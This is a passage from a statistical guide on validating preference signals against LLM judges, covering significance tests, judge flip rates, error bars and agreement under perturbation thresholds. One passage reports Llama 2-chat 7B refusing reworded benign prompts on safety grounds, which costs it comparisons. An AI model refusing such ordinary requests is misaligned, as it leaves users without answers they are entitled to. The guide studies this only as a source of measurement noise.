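When two signals score the same pairs, the difference between their agreement rates may be due to chance. McNemar's test checks this using only the pairs where exactly one signal agrees with the judge, because pairs where both agree or both disagree do not show which signal agrees more often.

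In the two-system example, the signal agrees with the judge on 224 pairs and the rule that always picks system 1 agrees on 210. Both are right on 182 pairs. The signal alone is right on 42, and the rule alone is right on 28. If the two were equally good, each of these 70 pairs would be equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin. If *n* is the number of such pairs and *m* is the larger of the two counts, the exact test gives

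*p* = 2 × P(at least *m* heads in *n* fair coin tosses)

Here, *n* is 70 and *m* is 42, so *p* is about 0.12. A gap at least this large would appear about 12% of the time if the signal and the rule were equally good. Although the signal reaches 80% agreement, these 280 pairs do not clearly show that it is better than always picking system 1.

The same 5-point gap can be much stronger evidence when the two signals usually make the same choices. Suppose an earlier version of the signal also agrees with the judge on 210 pairs, but the two versions differ on only 20 pairs, with the new version matching the judge on 17 and the old one on three. Then *p* is about 0.003. Agreement rates alone can't distinguish these cases, so the evaluator should also publish the number of pairs on which only one signal matches the judge.

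The test can also compare two prompts or two versions of a judge. Zhao and colleagues used it to compare the "correctness first" prompt with their two-step method. The difference was significant for Claude and DeepSeek, but not for GPT-5.5 (*p* = 1), which picked the complete response 99% of the time with both.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, so the evaluator should combine the verdicts from the two orders of each pair into one before running it. Counting them separately would make the sample look twice as large as it is. Pairs built from the same instruction cause a similar problem.

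## Repeated runs, seeds and error bars

Papers often report the mean agreement rate over several seeds, but the spread between seeds reflects only what the seeds change. A seed can control at least five things in a validation.

| What the seed changes | What the spread over five seeds measures |
|---|---|
| Sampling of the responses | How much the result depends on what the models happened to write |
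| The perturbation | How much it depends on which words, or which random noise, the perturbation changed |
| Choice of pairs | How much it depends on which pairs the evaluator drew |
| Presentation order | How much the judge's position bias moves the result |
| The judge's own sampling | How much the verdicts vary when nothing in the prompt changes |

Two papers could both report 80.0% agreement with a standard deviation of 0.6 points over five seeds, even if one drew new responses for each seed and the other only reran the judge on the same prompts. The first result would be much stronger evidence that the agreement rate is stable.

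*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from drawing new answers to the same questions, from data noise, which comes from a limited sample of questions. Of the seeds in the table, only the one that chooses pairs captures data noise, and it can understate that noise. If each seed picks 200 pairs from the same pool of 280, the samples overlap heavily, so an agreement rate near 80% would vary by only about 1.5 points between seeds, compared with a standard error of 2.8 points for 200 independent pairs.

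### Why temperature 0 does not fix the verdict

The same prompt can produce different verdicts even at temperature 0. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and at temperature 0 it always picks the token with the highest score. But those scores change slightly from call to call, so the top token can change too.

The changes start with rounding. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1 (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). The order can change between runs because providers process requests from many users in batches, and it can depend on the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, concluded that varying server load is the main reason the same request gets different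 answers (quoted in Willison, 2025). The calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but users cannot choose which batch their request joins (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

A tiny change in token scores alters the output only when the top two tokens are almost tied, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026). For a judge that replies with a single letter, that happens when it rates the two responses about equally. A judge that writes an analysis first has many more chances to diverge between runs, because one different word early on can change the rest of the analysis. Microsoft's *reproducible output* documentation warns that longer outputs are generally less deterministic, even with a fixed seed.

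A fixed API seed does not solve the problem either. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference lists the seed setting as deprecated and describes it as a "best effort", with the caveat that "Determinism is not guaranteed". The API also returns a fingerprint that identifies the provider's current configuration, so an evaluator can detect some changes. But OpenAI (2023) warned that replies could occasionally differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint matched.

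Temperature 0 also hides close decisions. A judge that picks response A 60% of the time at temperature 1 will pick it almost every time at temperature 0. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. With one answer per question, the variance is 1/4 at either temperature. At temperature 1, two-thirds of that variance comes from sampling, which repeated answers can average away. At temperature 0, all of it comes from differences between questions, which repeats cannot reduce. If a judge gives its verdict in a single token and its provider reveals the token probabilities, an evaluator can use those to avoid sampling noise without repeats.

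### How often repeated verdicts change

The flip rate is the share of repeated identical judge calls that differ from the judge's most frequent verdict. Averaged over prompts, it equals 1 minus the repetition stability that Shi and colleagues measured, so GPT-4's flip rate on MT-Bench was about 3%. Using few repeats underestimates the flip rate. If a judge gives its less common verdict 20% of the time, the flip rate measured from three repeats will be only 16% on average.

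Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge*, measured flip rates with far more repeats. The study used 29 pairs of responses, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, on tasks in ten categories, including writing, coding, mathematics and ethics. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched responses. When the judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored them separately, the two sets averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The judges then compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1, with ties allowed.

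| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Pairs with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Mean flip rate at temperature 0 (10 trials) | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| Same majority verdict with a reworded prompt | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The overall mean was 13.6%, and for each judge, 28% of pairs exceeded 20%. The highest figure can exceed 50% because there were three possible verdicts. On the pair with that figure, GPT-4.1-mini called a tie most often, but only 44% of the time.

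Most of the instability came from about half of the pairs. Averaged over both judges, the mean flip rate was 2.9% for 14 pairs and 23.6% for the other 15. The unstable pairs were mostly coding, writing and reasoning tasks, but each category had only two to four pairs, so the differences between categories could be due to chance.

Yagubyan randomized the order of the responses from trial to trial, so the flip rate includes changes caused by position bias as well as by the judge's sampling. Position bias may explain part of the result at temperature 0, where GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven pairs and had a flip rate of 50% on one of them. Yagubyan attributes these flips to nondeterministic inference, but if the order still varied, a judge that always picked the same slot would also have a flip rate near 50%.

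Yagubyan next tested how many trials a majority vote needs to recover the 50-trial verdict. A single trial matched that verdict 86.6% of the time. About three trials were enough for 90%, and 11 for 95%. On the 15 unstable pairs, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and even 50 did not reach 95%.

The need for 11 trials shows that an average flip rate can hide large differences between pairs. If every pair had a flip rate of 13.6% and only two possible verdicts, the majority of three trials would be right 95% of the time. But for a pair with a flip rate of 45%, the majority of 11 trials is right only 63% of the time. An evaluator could therefore judge every pair three times and use the remaining calls on pairs with split verdicts.

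Prompt wording also mattered. Yagubyan compared the original prompt with one that asked for the same decision but told the judge to think step by step, using ten of the pairs and 20 trials each. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 combinations of judge and pair, and the flip rate changed by 13.4 points on average. Some of those majorities would probably have changed without any rewording, since 20 trials are too few to establish the majority verdict on the least stable pairs. Changing the judge had a similar effect, with majority verdicts differing on seven of the 29 pairs.

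The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of the flip rate in other validations. With only 29 pairs, the 95% interval for each judge's mean runs from about 8% to 20%. Both judges are small OpenAI models from the GPT-4 era, and the closely matched responses make flips more likely. The study is better evidence that flips concentrate in a minority of pairs. Evaluators should measure the flip rate with their own judge on a sample of their own pairs.

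Each repeated call must also produce a new reply. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of benchmarks that use model judges, found that 99.8% of the first repeats were identical copies of earlier replies, because the service relaying the requests had cached them. These copies would have made the judges seem perfectly consistent. Anand noticed the problem because the copies had the same response identifiers as the earlier replies, so the identifier is worth saving for every call.

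### How far to trust a single verdict

A judge with a flip rate of 0 can still make the same mistake on every run. *Can We Trust This Evaluation* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) presents SCUR, a method for estimating, without human labels, which verdicts are likely to be wrong. It needs several judges whose verdict probabilities are available.

SCUR first fits a model that predicts each judge's verdict on a pair from the other judges' verdicts. It then computes three warning signs: how close the predicted preference is to 50%, how uncertain the judges are or how far they depart from the predictions, and how much the verdicts change with the response order or the judging instructions. It converts each sign to a percentile among other pairs. If these percentiles are *u*, *c* and *s*, then

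risk = 1 − [(1 − *u*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)]^(1/3)

For one pair from LLMBar, the percentiles were 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, which gave a risk of 0.79. Three of the five judges picked the wrong response.

On Chatbot Arena, the majority of a 17-judge panel contradicted the user's vote on 34% of pairs. This rate fell to 20% when Ba and colleagues kept only the half of the pairs that SCUR rated least risky, and to 25% when they ranked pairs by how evenly the judges' votes split instead. On LLMBar, the error rate fell from 37% to 24% with SCUR and to 31% with the vote split, but each test used only about 83 pairs.

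SCUR can also detect some errors that a vote count would miss. On one Chatbot Arena pair, every judge picked the response the user had rejected, but SCUR gave the verdict a risk of 0.97 because the judges' probabilities changed unusually sharply when the responses swapped places.

The method is expensive for a routine validation. Ba and colleagues made 30 calls per pair on LLMBar, using two response orders, three sets of judging instructions and five judges. An evaluator who can afford the method could have people judge the riskiest pairs. Dropping those pairs from the validation instead would probably inflate the agreement rate, because they are also likely to be the hardest for the signal.

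### The agreement ceiling

When the judge is inconsistent, even a perfect signal cannot match every verdict. Suppose the judge must pick a winner. Let *f* be the probability that a single run departs from the judge's majority verdict, and let *a* be the probability that the signal matches the majority verdict. The signal then matches a single run in two cases: when it matches the majority and the run does too, or when both depart from it. If these departures are independent, then

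agreement with one run = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

With *a* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.136, this gives 0.778 + 0.014 = 0.79. A signal that matches the majority verdict on 90% of pairs would therefore appear to agree on only 79%. A perfect signal would reach the agreement ceiling of 1 − *f*, or 86.4%. Yagubyan's flip rate includes ties and order effects, so it is only illustrative here.

Solving the formula for *a* corrects an observed agreement rate for the judge's flips:

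*a* = (observed agreement − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*)

An observed rate of 80% would correspond to 91% agreement with the majority verdict. The evaluator should report both figures, because the corrected 91% depends on *f* and on the assumption of independence.

Two runs of the judge are enough for a rough estimate of *f*. They agree with probability *r* = (1 − *f*)² + *f*², so

*f* = (1 − √(2*r* − 1)) / 2

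With *f* = 0.136, the two runs of the judge agree on 76.5% of pairs. A signal that agrees with one run on 79% of pairs would match that run more often than a second run does, even though the signal disagrees with the judge's majority verdict on 10% of pairs.

These formulas assume that every pair has the same flip rate, which was clearly false in Yagubyan's data. Suppose half the pairs never flip and the other half flip 27.2% of the time, so the average is still 13.6%. The signal's agreement with one run is then 82% if its errors all fall on the unstable pairs and 76% if they all fall on the stable pairs. The two-run estimate would also be too low, at about 11%. The ceiling for a perfect signal remains 86.4% because it depends only on the average flip rate.

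Taking a majority vote over several GPT-4 runs raises the maximum agreement the automatic signal can reach with GPT-4. Counting only winners that stay the same when the order of the two responses is swapped usually raises it too, because this removes many of the pairs without a clear GPT-4 preference.

### Error bars on the 280 pairs

In the 400-pair example, the judge picked the same winner in both orders on 280 pairs, and the signal agreed on 224 of them. Suppose the evaluator reruns the judge five times on these 280 pairs, gets a clear winner every time, and counts 222, 225, 226, 223 and 224 matches with the signal. The mean agreement is 80.0%, and the standard deviation is 1.6 matches, or 0.6 percentage points.

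A 95% confidence interval based only on these five runs would be 80.0% plus or minus 0.7 points. (With five values, the multiplier for the standard error is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96.) The interval describes how precisely the evaluator knows the agreement rate on these particular 280 pairs.

Most readers want to know how the signal would do on other pairs like them. The standard error for that question is

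√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.80 × 0.20/280) = 2.4 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.7 points, on either side, so it runs from 75.3% to 84.7%. It is almost seven times as wide as the interval from the reruns because a new sample could contain more pairs on which the signal fails, while the reruns all used the same pairs.

Miller's formula shows how much each source contributes. Let *V*ₚ be the variance between pairs in their probability of a match, *V*ⱼ the average variance between runs on the same pair, and *K* the number of runs per pair. Then

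variance of the agreement rate = (*V*ₚ + *V*ⱼ/*K*) / *n*

For a single run, *V*ₚ + *V*ⱼ = 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The match counts in the five runs have a variance of 2.5, so *V*ⱼ is 2.5/280, or about 0.009. The judge's inconsistency therefore accounts for about 6% of the variance and the choice of pairs for the other 94%. Five runs would narrow the interval only from 4.7 to 4.6 points, while doubling the number of pairs would narrow it to 3.3.

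Judge noise can still matter when two results are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini score 200 items per task ten times. The resulting intervals were narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

Many papers do not report enough information for such calculations. Anand examined 227 papers that used a model judge to compare systems. About 20% stated whether the evaluation was repeated, and 46% reported a measure of uncertainty.

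### Clustering and the bootstrap

The simple standard error assumes that the pairs are independent, which is reasonable in the example because each pair comes from a different instruction. Suppose instead that the 280 pairs came from 70 instructions, with four pairs each. If matches on the same instruction have a correlation of *ρ* and each instruction has *m* pairs, the variance grows by a factor of

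1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With *ρ* = 0.3, this factor is 1.9, which widens the interval from 4.7 to 6.5 points. The 280 pairs are then only as informative as 147 independent ones. Miller found a larger effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Repeated verdicts on the same pair form a cluster too. Treating the five reruns as 1,400 independent verdicts would give an interval of 2.1 points, less than half the correct width. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, can group repeated samples of the same item to avoid this mistake.

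The bootstrap handles clustering without a formula. The evaluator draws instructions at random with replacement until the new sample has as many as the original, so some instructions appear several times and others not at all. Each drawn instruction keeps all its pairs and verdicts. The evaluator then recomputes the agreement rate, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

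Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average of many independent scores. It is more useful for kappa, or for an agreement rate that leaves out ties. For that rate, the evaluator should resample all 400 pairs, including ties, because the number of decided pairs would also vary in a new sample.

A bootstrap interval reflects only the variation in the data, so if one judge produced all the verdicts, it doesn't account for differences between judges. Anand found that resampling only the test items made intervals 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow for comparisons meant to hold across judges. Anand's judges scored responses one at a time. When they compared pairs instead, they agreed much more closely on which systems were better, although this test covered only 11 systems. Judges can rank systems similarly and still disagree on many individual pairs, as Yagubyan's two judges did.

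### More pairs or more repeats

If judge calls are the only cost, new pairs are always the better purchase for a precise agreement rate. With a budget of *B* runs, *n* equals *B*/*K*, and Miller's formula becomes

variance = (*K* × *V*ₚ + *V*ⱼ) / *B*

Raising *K* can only increase this. Anand likewise found that running each item once and using the remaining calls for more items or more judges was better than repeating runs, at every budget examined from 120 to 1,080 calls.

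But a new pair may also need new responses, a reference answer or a person to check it. If preparing a pair costs *C* times as much as one judge run, a second run on every pair is worthwhile when

*C* > 2*V*ₚ / *V*ⱼ

For the 280 pairs, the right side is about 34, so the evaluator should almost always add more pairs. If the judge flips 13.6% of the time and the signal matches its majority verdict on 90% of pairs, *V*ₚ is 0.048 and *V*ⱼ is 0.118. The right side is then about 0.8, and a second run is worthwhile even if preparing a pair costs slightly less than judging it.

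Another option is to generate new responses to the same instructions. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three responses to each question from every model and had a panel of judges grade each response three times. Scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between responses as between gradings of the same response, so the benchmark's developers recommend spending on new responses before more gradings.

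An evaluator who spends most of the budget on new pairs still needs some repeats to estimate the flip rate and the agreement ceiling. Running the judge several times on 50 to 100 randomly chosen pairs would be enough for rough figures.

The number of pairs needed depends on the precision required. For a 95% interval of *h* on either side,

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *h*²

At 80% agreement, an interval of ±3 points requires 683 decided pairs. If the judge picks the same winner in both orders on only 70% of pairs, as in the example, the evaluator has to build about 976 pairs.

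Comparing two signals on the same pairs can take more or fewer, depending on how often exactly one of them matches the judge. If that share is *d* and the true gap between the agreement rates is *δ*, Miller's sample-size formula gives

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The signal and the rule that always picks system 1 had a 5-point gap, with exactly one of them right on 25% of the pairs. Detecting such a gap reliably would take about 780 pairs. For the two versions of the signal that differed on only 7% of pairs, about 220 would be enough.

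Adding more pairs does not reduce variation that affects a whole run. Suppose the evaluator makes worse responses by adding random noise to a model's weights, and one seed determines the noise for every pair. If the agreement rate would vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points even with unlimited pairs, a single seed leaves a 95% margin of error of at least ±5.9 points. With 280 pairs, the total margin is ±7.5 points. Using five noise seeds on the same instructions would reduce it to about ±5.4, so an evaluator who tests a random perturbation should use several seeds as well as more pairs.

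## Why agreement can fall at higher perturbation thresholds

Agreement can fall when the perturbation threshold is raised, even if the signal and the judge are as accurate as before. A higher threshold keeps only the pairs with larger changes, but a large change to a text doesn't always make it much worse. Raising the threshold also changes the mix of pairs. Evaluators usually expect agreement to rise with the threshold because large differences should be easier to judge than small ones, and published results support this for differences in quality.

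### Why agreement usually rises

Let *g* be the quality gap between two responses, and suppose the signal and the judge each pick the better one with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*g*))

If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability *P*² + (1 − *P*)². This is 50% when the gap is 0, 61% when it is 1, and 91% when it is 3.

Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern between GPT-4 and people on MT-Bench. For each pair of models, they excluded tied votes and compared the agreement rate with the difference between the models' win rates. Agreement rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. Part of this rise is automatic, because a rule that always picks the stronger model also agrees with people more often as the difference grows. The same was true of the summaries that Rafailov and colleagues tested.

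*DecipherPref* (Hu, Song et al., 2023) provides better evidence because it measured the gap separately for each pair. It took summaries of Reddit posts that people had rated from 1 to 7, paired those with different ratings, and had GPT-4 pick the better one. The last two columns of the table, calculated from its results, show what happens when an evaluator sets a minimum gap.

| Rating gap | Pairs with this gap | GPT-4 agrees | Pairs with at least this gap | GPT-4 agrees |
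|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 802 | 68.8% | 2,058 | 79.6% |
| 2 | 576 | 80.9% | 1,256 | 86.4% |
| 3 | 358 | 87.7% | 680 | 91.2% |
| 4 | 179 | 92.1% | 322 | 95.0% |
| 5 | 101 | 98.0% | 143 | 98.6% |
| 6 | 42 | 100% | 42 | 100% |

Hu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 5,000 pairs for which people had reported how confident they were. GPT-4 agreed with them on 61% of pairs where they called one summary "possibly" better and 81% where they called it "definitely" better. Some of the disagreement on close pairs probably comes from noise in the human ratings.

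*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses labels that indicate which of two preferences is stronger. To simulate human error, it flips these labels more often when the two preferences are similar in strength.

### When a larger change is not a worse one

The people in these studies rated quality directly. A perturbation threshold is usually based on how much a text has changed, which can be a poor guide to quality.

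In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) tested three such measures on multiple-choice questions. They altered 96 questions and 96 written chains of reasoning, and a human annotator rated each change from 0 (the reasoning stayed intact) to 3 (support clearly shifted to another answer). The table shows how closely each measure correlated with those ratings.

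| Measure of strength | Altered reasoning | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Change in how predictable the text is | −0.28 | 0.07 |
| Rating from Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.89 |

A threshold on embedding distance would have been almost useless for finding the changes that mattered. In one example, the altered text called bacon a vegetable instead of a meat, which greatly changes the meaning of the sentence but made no difference to the question at hand. The low correlations are partly due to the sample, because Le and colleagues deliberately included full paraphrases, which change many words but no facts. But an evaluator's pairs may include paraphrases too.

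When Le and colleagues used Gemini's ratings to measure strength, models generally changed their answers more often as strength increased. A scale that measures the right thing can therefore restore the expected pattern, although it requires another model call per pair.

### Stronger perturbations and higher thresholds

An evaluator can study larger changes by making each perturbation stronger or by raising the threshold. Stronger perturbations require creating new responses to the same instructions and judging them again. Raising the threshold reuses the existing verdicts but drops some of the pairs. In the sky example, a stronger perturbation might add ten sentences to the answer instead of one, while a higher threshold might drop the sky question because its perturbation was too small.

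The first of these operations shows how agreement changes with the perturbation, while the second compares sets of pairs that may also differ in topic, difficulty and type of perturbation.

Even the first can lower agreement. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) added small restrictions, such as "do not use commas", to 40 prompts. GPT-4o-mini compared each restricted response with an unrestricted one and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic. The table shows the average change in this rating.

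| Model | No commas | No commas or colons | No commas or bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −27.0% | −29.8% | −24.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −60.9% | −60.5% | −38.8% |
| Mistral 7B | −19.0% | −31.2% | −3.2% |

If strength is measured by the number of added constraints, a stronger perturbation does not always do more damage. Adding a second ban, on colons, did little further damage for Llama and Qwen, and adding one on bullet points instead reduced the damage for all three models. Mistral's responses improved slightly when the only ban was on bullet points.

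A preference signal that always picks the unrestricted response, as a constructed label would, agrees with GPT-4o-mini on 83% of pairs of Mistral's responses when the ban covers commas. Adding colons to the ban raises agreement to 98%, while adding bullet points lowers it to 58%. With GPT-4o as the judge, adding bullet points lowers agreement from 85% to 73%. Each figure comes from only 40 pairs, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

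Raising a threshold has a simpler effect. Suppose it removes *m* pairs, on which the agreement rate is *b*, and leaves *n* pairs, on which it is *a*. Then

change in agreement = (*a* − *b*) × *m*/(*m* + *n*)

Agreement falls whenever the signal and the judge agreed more often on the removed pairs than on the remaining ones.

### A fall caused by selection alone

Suppose an evaluator has a new set of 400 pairs, and the judge clearly prefers one response in each. The perturbation damaged the content of one response in 300 pairs and changed only the style in the other 100. At every threshold, the signal agrees with the judge on 90% of the content-damaged pairs and 50% of the style-only pairs.

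| Threshold | Content-damaged pairs | Style-only pairs | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 270 of 300 agree | 50 of 100 agree | 320/400 = 80% |
| High | 54 of 60 agree | 30 of 60 agree | 84/120 = 70% |

The overall agreement rate falls by 10 points, even though the rate within each type of pair is unchanged. It falls because the higher threshold removes 80% of the content-damaged pairs but only 40% of the style-only pairs. This can easily happen when perturbation size is measured by edit share, since a harmless rewording can have a higher edit share than a serious error.

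If *c* is the share of content-damaged pairs, then

agreement rate = 0.9*c* + 0.5(1 − *c*) = 0.5 + 0.4*c*

The share *c* falls from 75% to 50%, which accounts for the whole drop.

The overall rate can fall even when the signal improves. Suppose the signal agrees with the judge on 57 of the 60 content-damaged pairs above the high threshold, or 95%, while agreement on the style-only pairs stays at 50%. The overall rate is then 87/120, or 72.5%, down from the original 80%. With the same mix of pairs as at the low threshold, agreement would instead rise to 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 50% ≈ 84%.

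### Both responses fail

Stronger perturbations usually widen the quality gap between two responses if they damage only one, but some perturbations affect both. For example, if an evaluator adds noise to a model's weights and then samples two responses from that model, severe noise may make both nonsense and leave the judge no basis for preferring either.

Suppose with mild noise, the judge has a real preference on 80 of 100 pairs and chooses at random on the rest. The signal matches 90% of the real preferences and half of the random choices, so it agrees on 72 + 10 = 82 pairs. With severe noise, the judge has a real preference on only 30 pairs, and agreement falls to 27 + 35 = 62 pairs.

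If the judge guesses independently in each order, counting only order-consistent winners removes only half of the guessed pairs, because the judge picks the same response twice on the other half by chance. The count therefore still includes 35 guesses at the severe level, and agreement is about 68%, compared with 86% at the mild level.

Judges become unstable when responses are very similar. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, then asked judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude on 24%. In Shi and colleagues' later test on ordinary MT-Bench pairs, GPT-4 was consistent on 82%. Yagubyan likewise found that pairs whose responses had nearly equal separate scores often had high flip rates.

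Most responses in Yagubyan's study were good, so it shows what happens when two responses are equally good, not when both are terrible. A judge might well behave the same way in both cases. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a study of models that extract text from documents, removes training pairs in which both responses are poor because they add noise, but it does not measure how judges handle such pairs.

### The signal measures surface change

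Some signals measure how different a text looks instead of whether it follows the instruction, which is the judge's criterion. Heavier rewording, for example, widens the ROUGE-L gap between the original and reworded responses without adding a fault for the judge to penalize.

The padded lists that Zheng and colleagues used to test for length bias are an extreme example, because the padding is a large change by edit share. A signal that picks the longer response would have agreed with GPT-4 on at most two of the 23 pairs, because GPT-4 rarely preferred the padded version.

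A signal can also miss damage that the judge detects. Most cheap signals score each response separately, and Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that separate scoring hid much of the loss from their restrictions. When GPT-4o-mini scored Llama's responses one at a time, the restrictions lowered the average score by 3.5%. When it compared the restricted and unrestricted responses side by side, the drop was 23.4%. For the ban on bullet points, the drop was zero with separate scoring and 12.9% side by side.

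A short answer can look fine on its own but incomplete next to a fuller one. But some of the gap may come from the criteria, since the separate score combined four qualities and the side-by-side figure covers only comprehensiveness. The result is also specific to a language model used as a scorer, and a reward model trained on comparisons might detect more of the damage.

### The instruction becomes a different task

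Some perturbations change the instruction, as when the question about the sky becomes one about red sunsets. The response to the modified instruction is worse only when judged against the original. If a bug in the evaluator's code sends the judge the modified instruction instead, the judge should prefer the sunset response.

Suppose the signal agrees with a correctly prompted judge on 90% of pairs, and showing the wrong instruction reverses the judge's preference. If the bug affects 20% of pairs, then

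agreement rate = 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 10% = 74%

If the bug affects every pair, agreement drops to 10% when the perturbation is large. The bug does little harm when the perturbation is small, because both responses still suit both versions of the instruction. The evaluator may therefore notice it only at high thresholds.

Sometimes neither version of the instruction is wrong, but the two lead to different verdicts. If the instruction bans commas, a judge of instruction following should penalize a response that uses them. A judge that sees only the original question will probably prefer that response if it is longer and more detailed. The evaluator has to decide which instruction defines "better" before building the pairs.

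Corrupting the instruction can also make the judge less accurate. In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) had GPT-5-mini classify texts increasingly corrupted by dropped words, swapped letters and typing errors. They fitted a straight line to accuracy against noise level, and the downward slope was statistically significant on all four text datasets. The model was classifying the sentiment of one text at a time, so the result may not carry over exactly to pairwise judging, but an evaluator who tests typos should still show the judge the clean instruction.

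When Khomiakov and Frellsen added noise to tables of numbers, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell significantly on only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 tasks that required predicting a number. They suggest that the model may have relied on shortcuts or memorized associations. Another possibility is that it had little accuracy to lose, since it tended to score lower on the unaffected classification tasks even without noise.

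### Refusals and shorter answers

A changed prompt can produce a refusal instead of a slightly worse answer. In *E-Bench*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2024) reworded 600 prompts and checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same. They had GPT-4 compare models' responses with those of an older OpenAI model. Llama 2-chat 7B won 71% of comparisons on the original prompts and 60% on the reworded ones. Typos lowered its win rate more, from 64% to 39% across all 805 prompts in the benchmark.

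Zhang and colleagues then examined the cases in which rewording turned a win into a loss. Most often, Llama 2-chat 7B had responded that something in the prompt was untrue. The next most common cause was a refusal to answer on safety grounds. GPT-4 did not show this pattern, so how often it occurs depends heavily on the model that writes the responses.

A judge will usually prefer a proper answer to a needless refusal. Many signals will also score the proper answer higher, which would raise agreement, but some score the refusal higher. Suppose a model replies, "I can't explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." Backward inference might guess that the instruction was "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue". All seven counted words in this guess occur in the real instruction, which has ten counted words, so the refusal scores 14/17 = 0.82. The good two-sentence answer scored only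 0.71. If stronger perturbations produce more such refusals, agreement will fall.

Shorter answers can also lower agreement, though less obviously. In one example from Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, banning commas cut a Llama response from 685 tokens to 297. Across three models, the restricted responses kept about half of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones. A signal that rewards brevity would usually disagree with the judges in this study, who tended to prefer the fuller responses.

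### Large margins can select the signal's errors

Evaluators sometimes set a threshold on the score margin instead of on perturbation size. A large margin means the signal scores one response much higher than the other, but part of that margin may be error.

Ordinary random error is not enough to make agreement fall. Suppose the true quality gap and the signal's error both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the margin is their sum, *M*, then the probability that the signal picks the better response is

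Φ(*M*/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 76% for a margin of 1 and 98% for a margin of 3. On average, half of the margin is error, but a larger margin is still better evidence.

Agreement can fall at higher thresholds if the signal occasionally makes very large errors. Suppose it agrees with the judge on 80% of 950 normal pairs but only 20% of another 50 pairs, where it badly misreads the task. Overall agreement is 77%. Now suppose only 19 of the normal pairs and 20 of the misread ones have margins above 5. If the signal agrees with the judge on 18 of those normal pairs and four of the misread ones, agreement above the threshold is 22/39, or 56%.

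*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an error like this in a public dataset. The prompt asked what Zulu soldiers were called and told the model to reply "No answer" if the text did not contain the answer. It did not, but a reward model scored a response that gave an answer anyway 6.2 higher than the correct reply. A second signal, based on how probable each response was to a language model, scored the correct reply 5.5 higher.

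Huang and colleagues compared two ways of selecting pairs. Let *R* be the reward model's margin and *L* the language model's margin, with positive numbers favouring the response that the reward model preferred:

*M*₊ = *R* − *L*

*M*ₐₚ = |*R*| − |*L*|

The Zulu pair scores 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7 on the first measure, nearly seven times the dataset average, but only 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7 on the second, below average. Huang and colleagues took the top 10% of pairs by each measure and had GPT-4 Turbo judge a sample of 1,000. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the reward model notably more often on the pairs selected by *M*ₐₚ.

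This is evidence that a large reward margin is less trustworthy when another signal strongly disagrees. It does not show that agreement falls as margins grow, because *M*₊ is designed to favour pairs on which the two signals conflict. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides similar evidence. People agreed with 69% of the labels when a baseline reward model was used to choose which labelled pairs to keep, and with 86% when two reward models both had to match the label, although some of the improvement may come from using better models.

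### Few pairs remain

High thresholds often leave little data. In the reasoning datasets that Le and colleagues examined, more than half of the perturbations were weak, and for most of the models that wrote the reasoning, fewer than 10% were strong. In Hu and colleagues' data, only 42 of 2,058 pairs had the largest rating gap. GPT-4 agreed with people on all 42, but the 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from about 92% to 100%.

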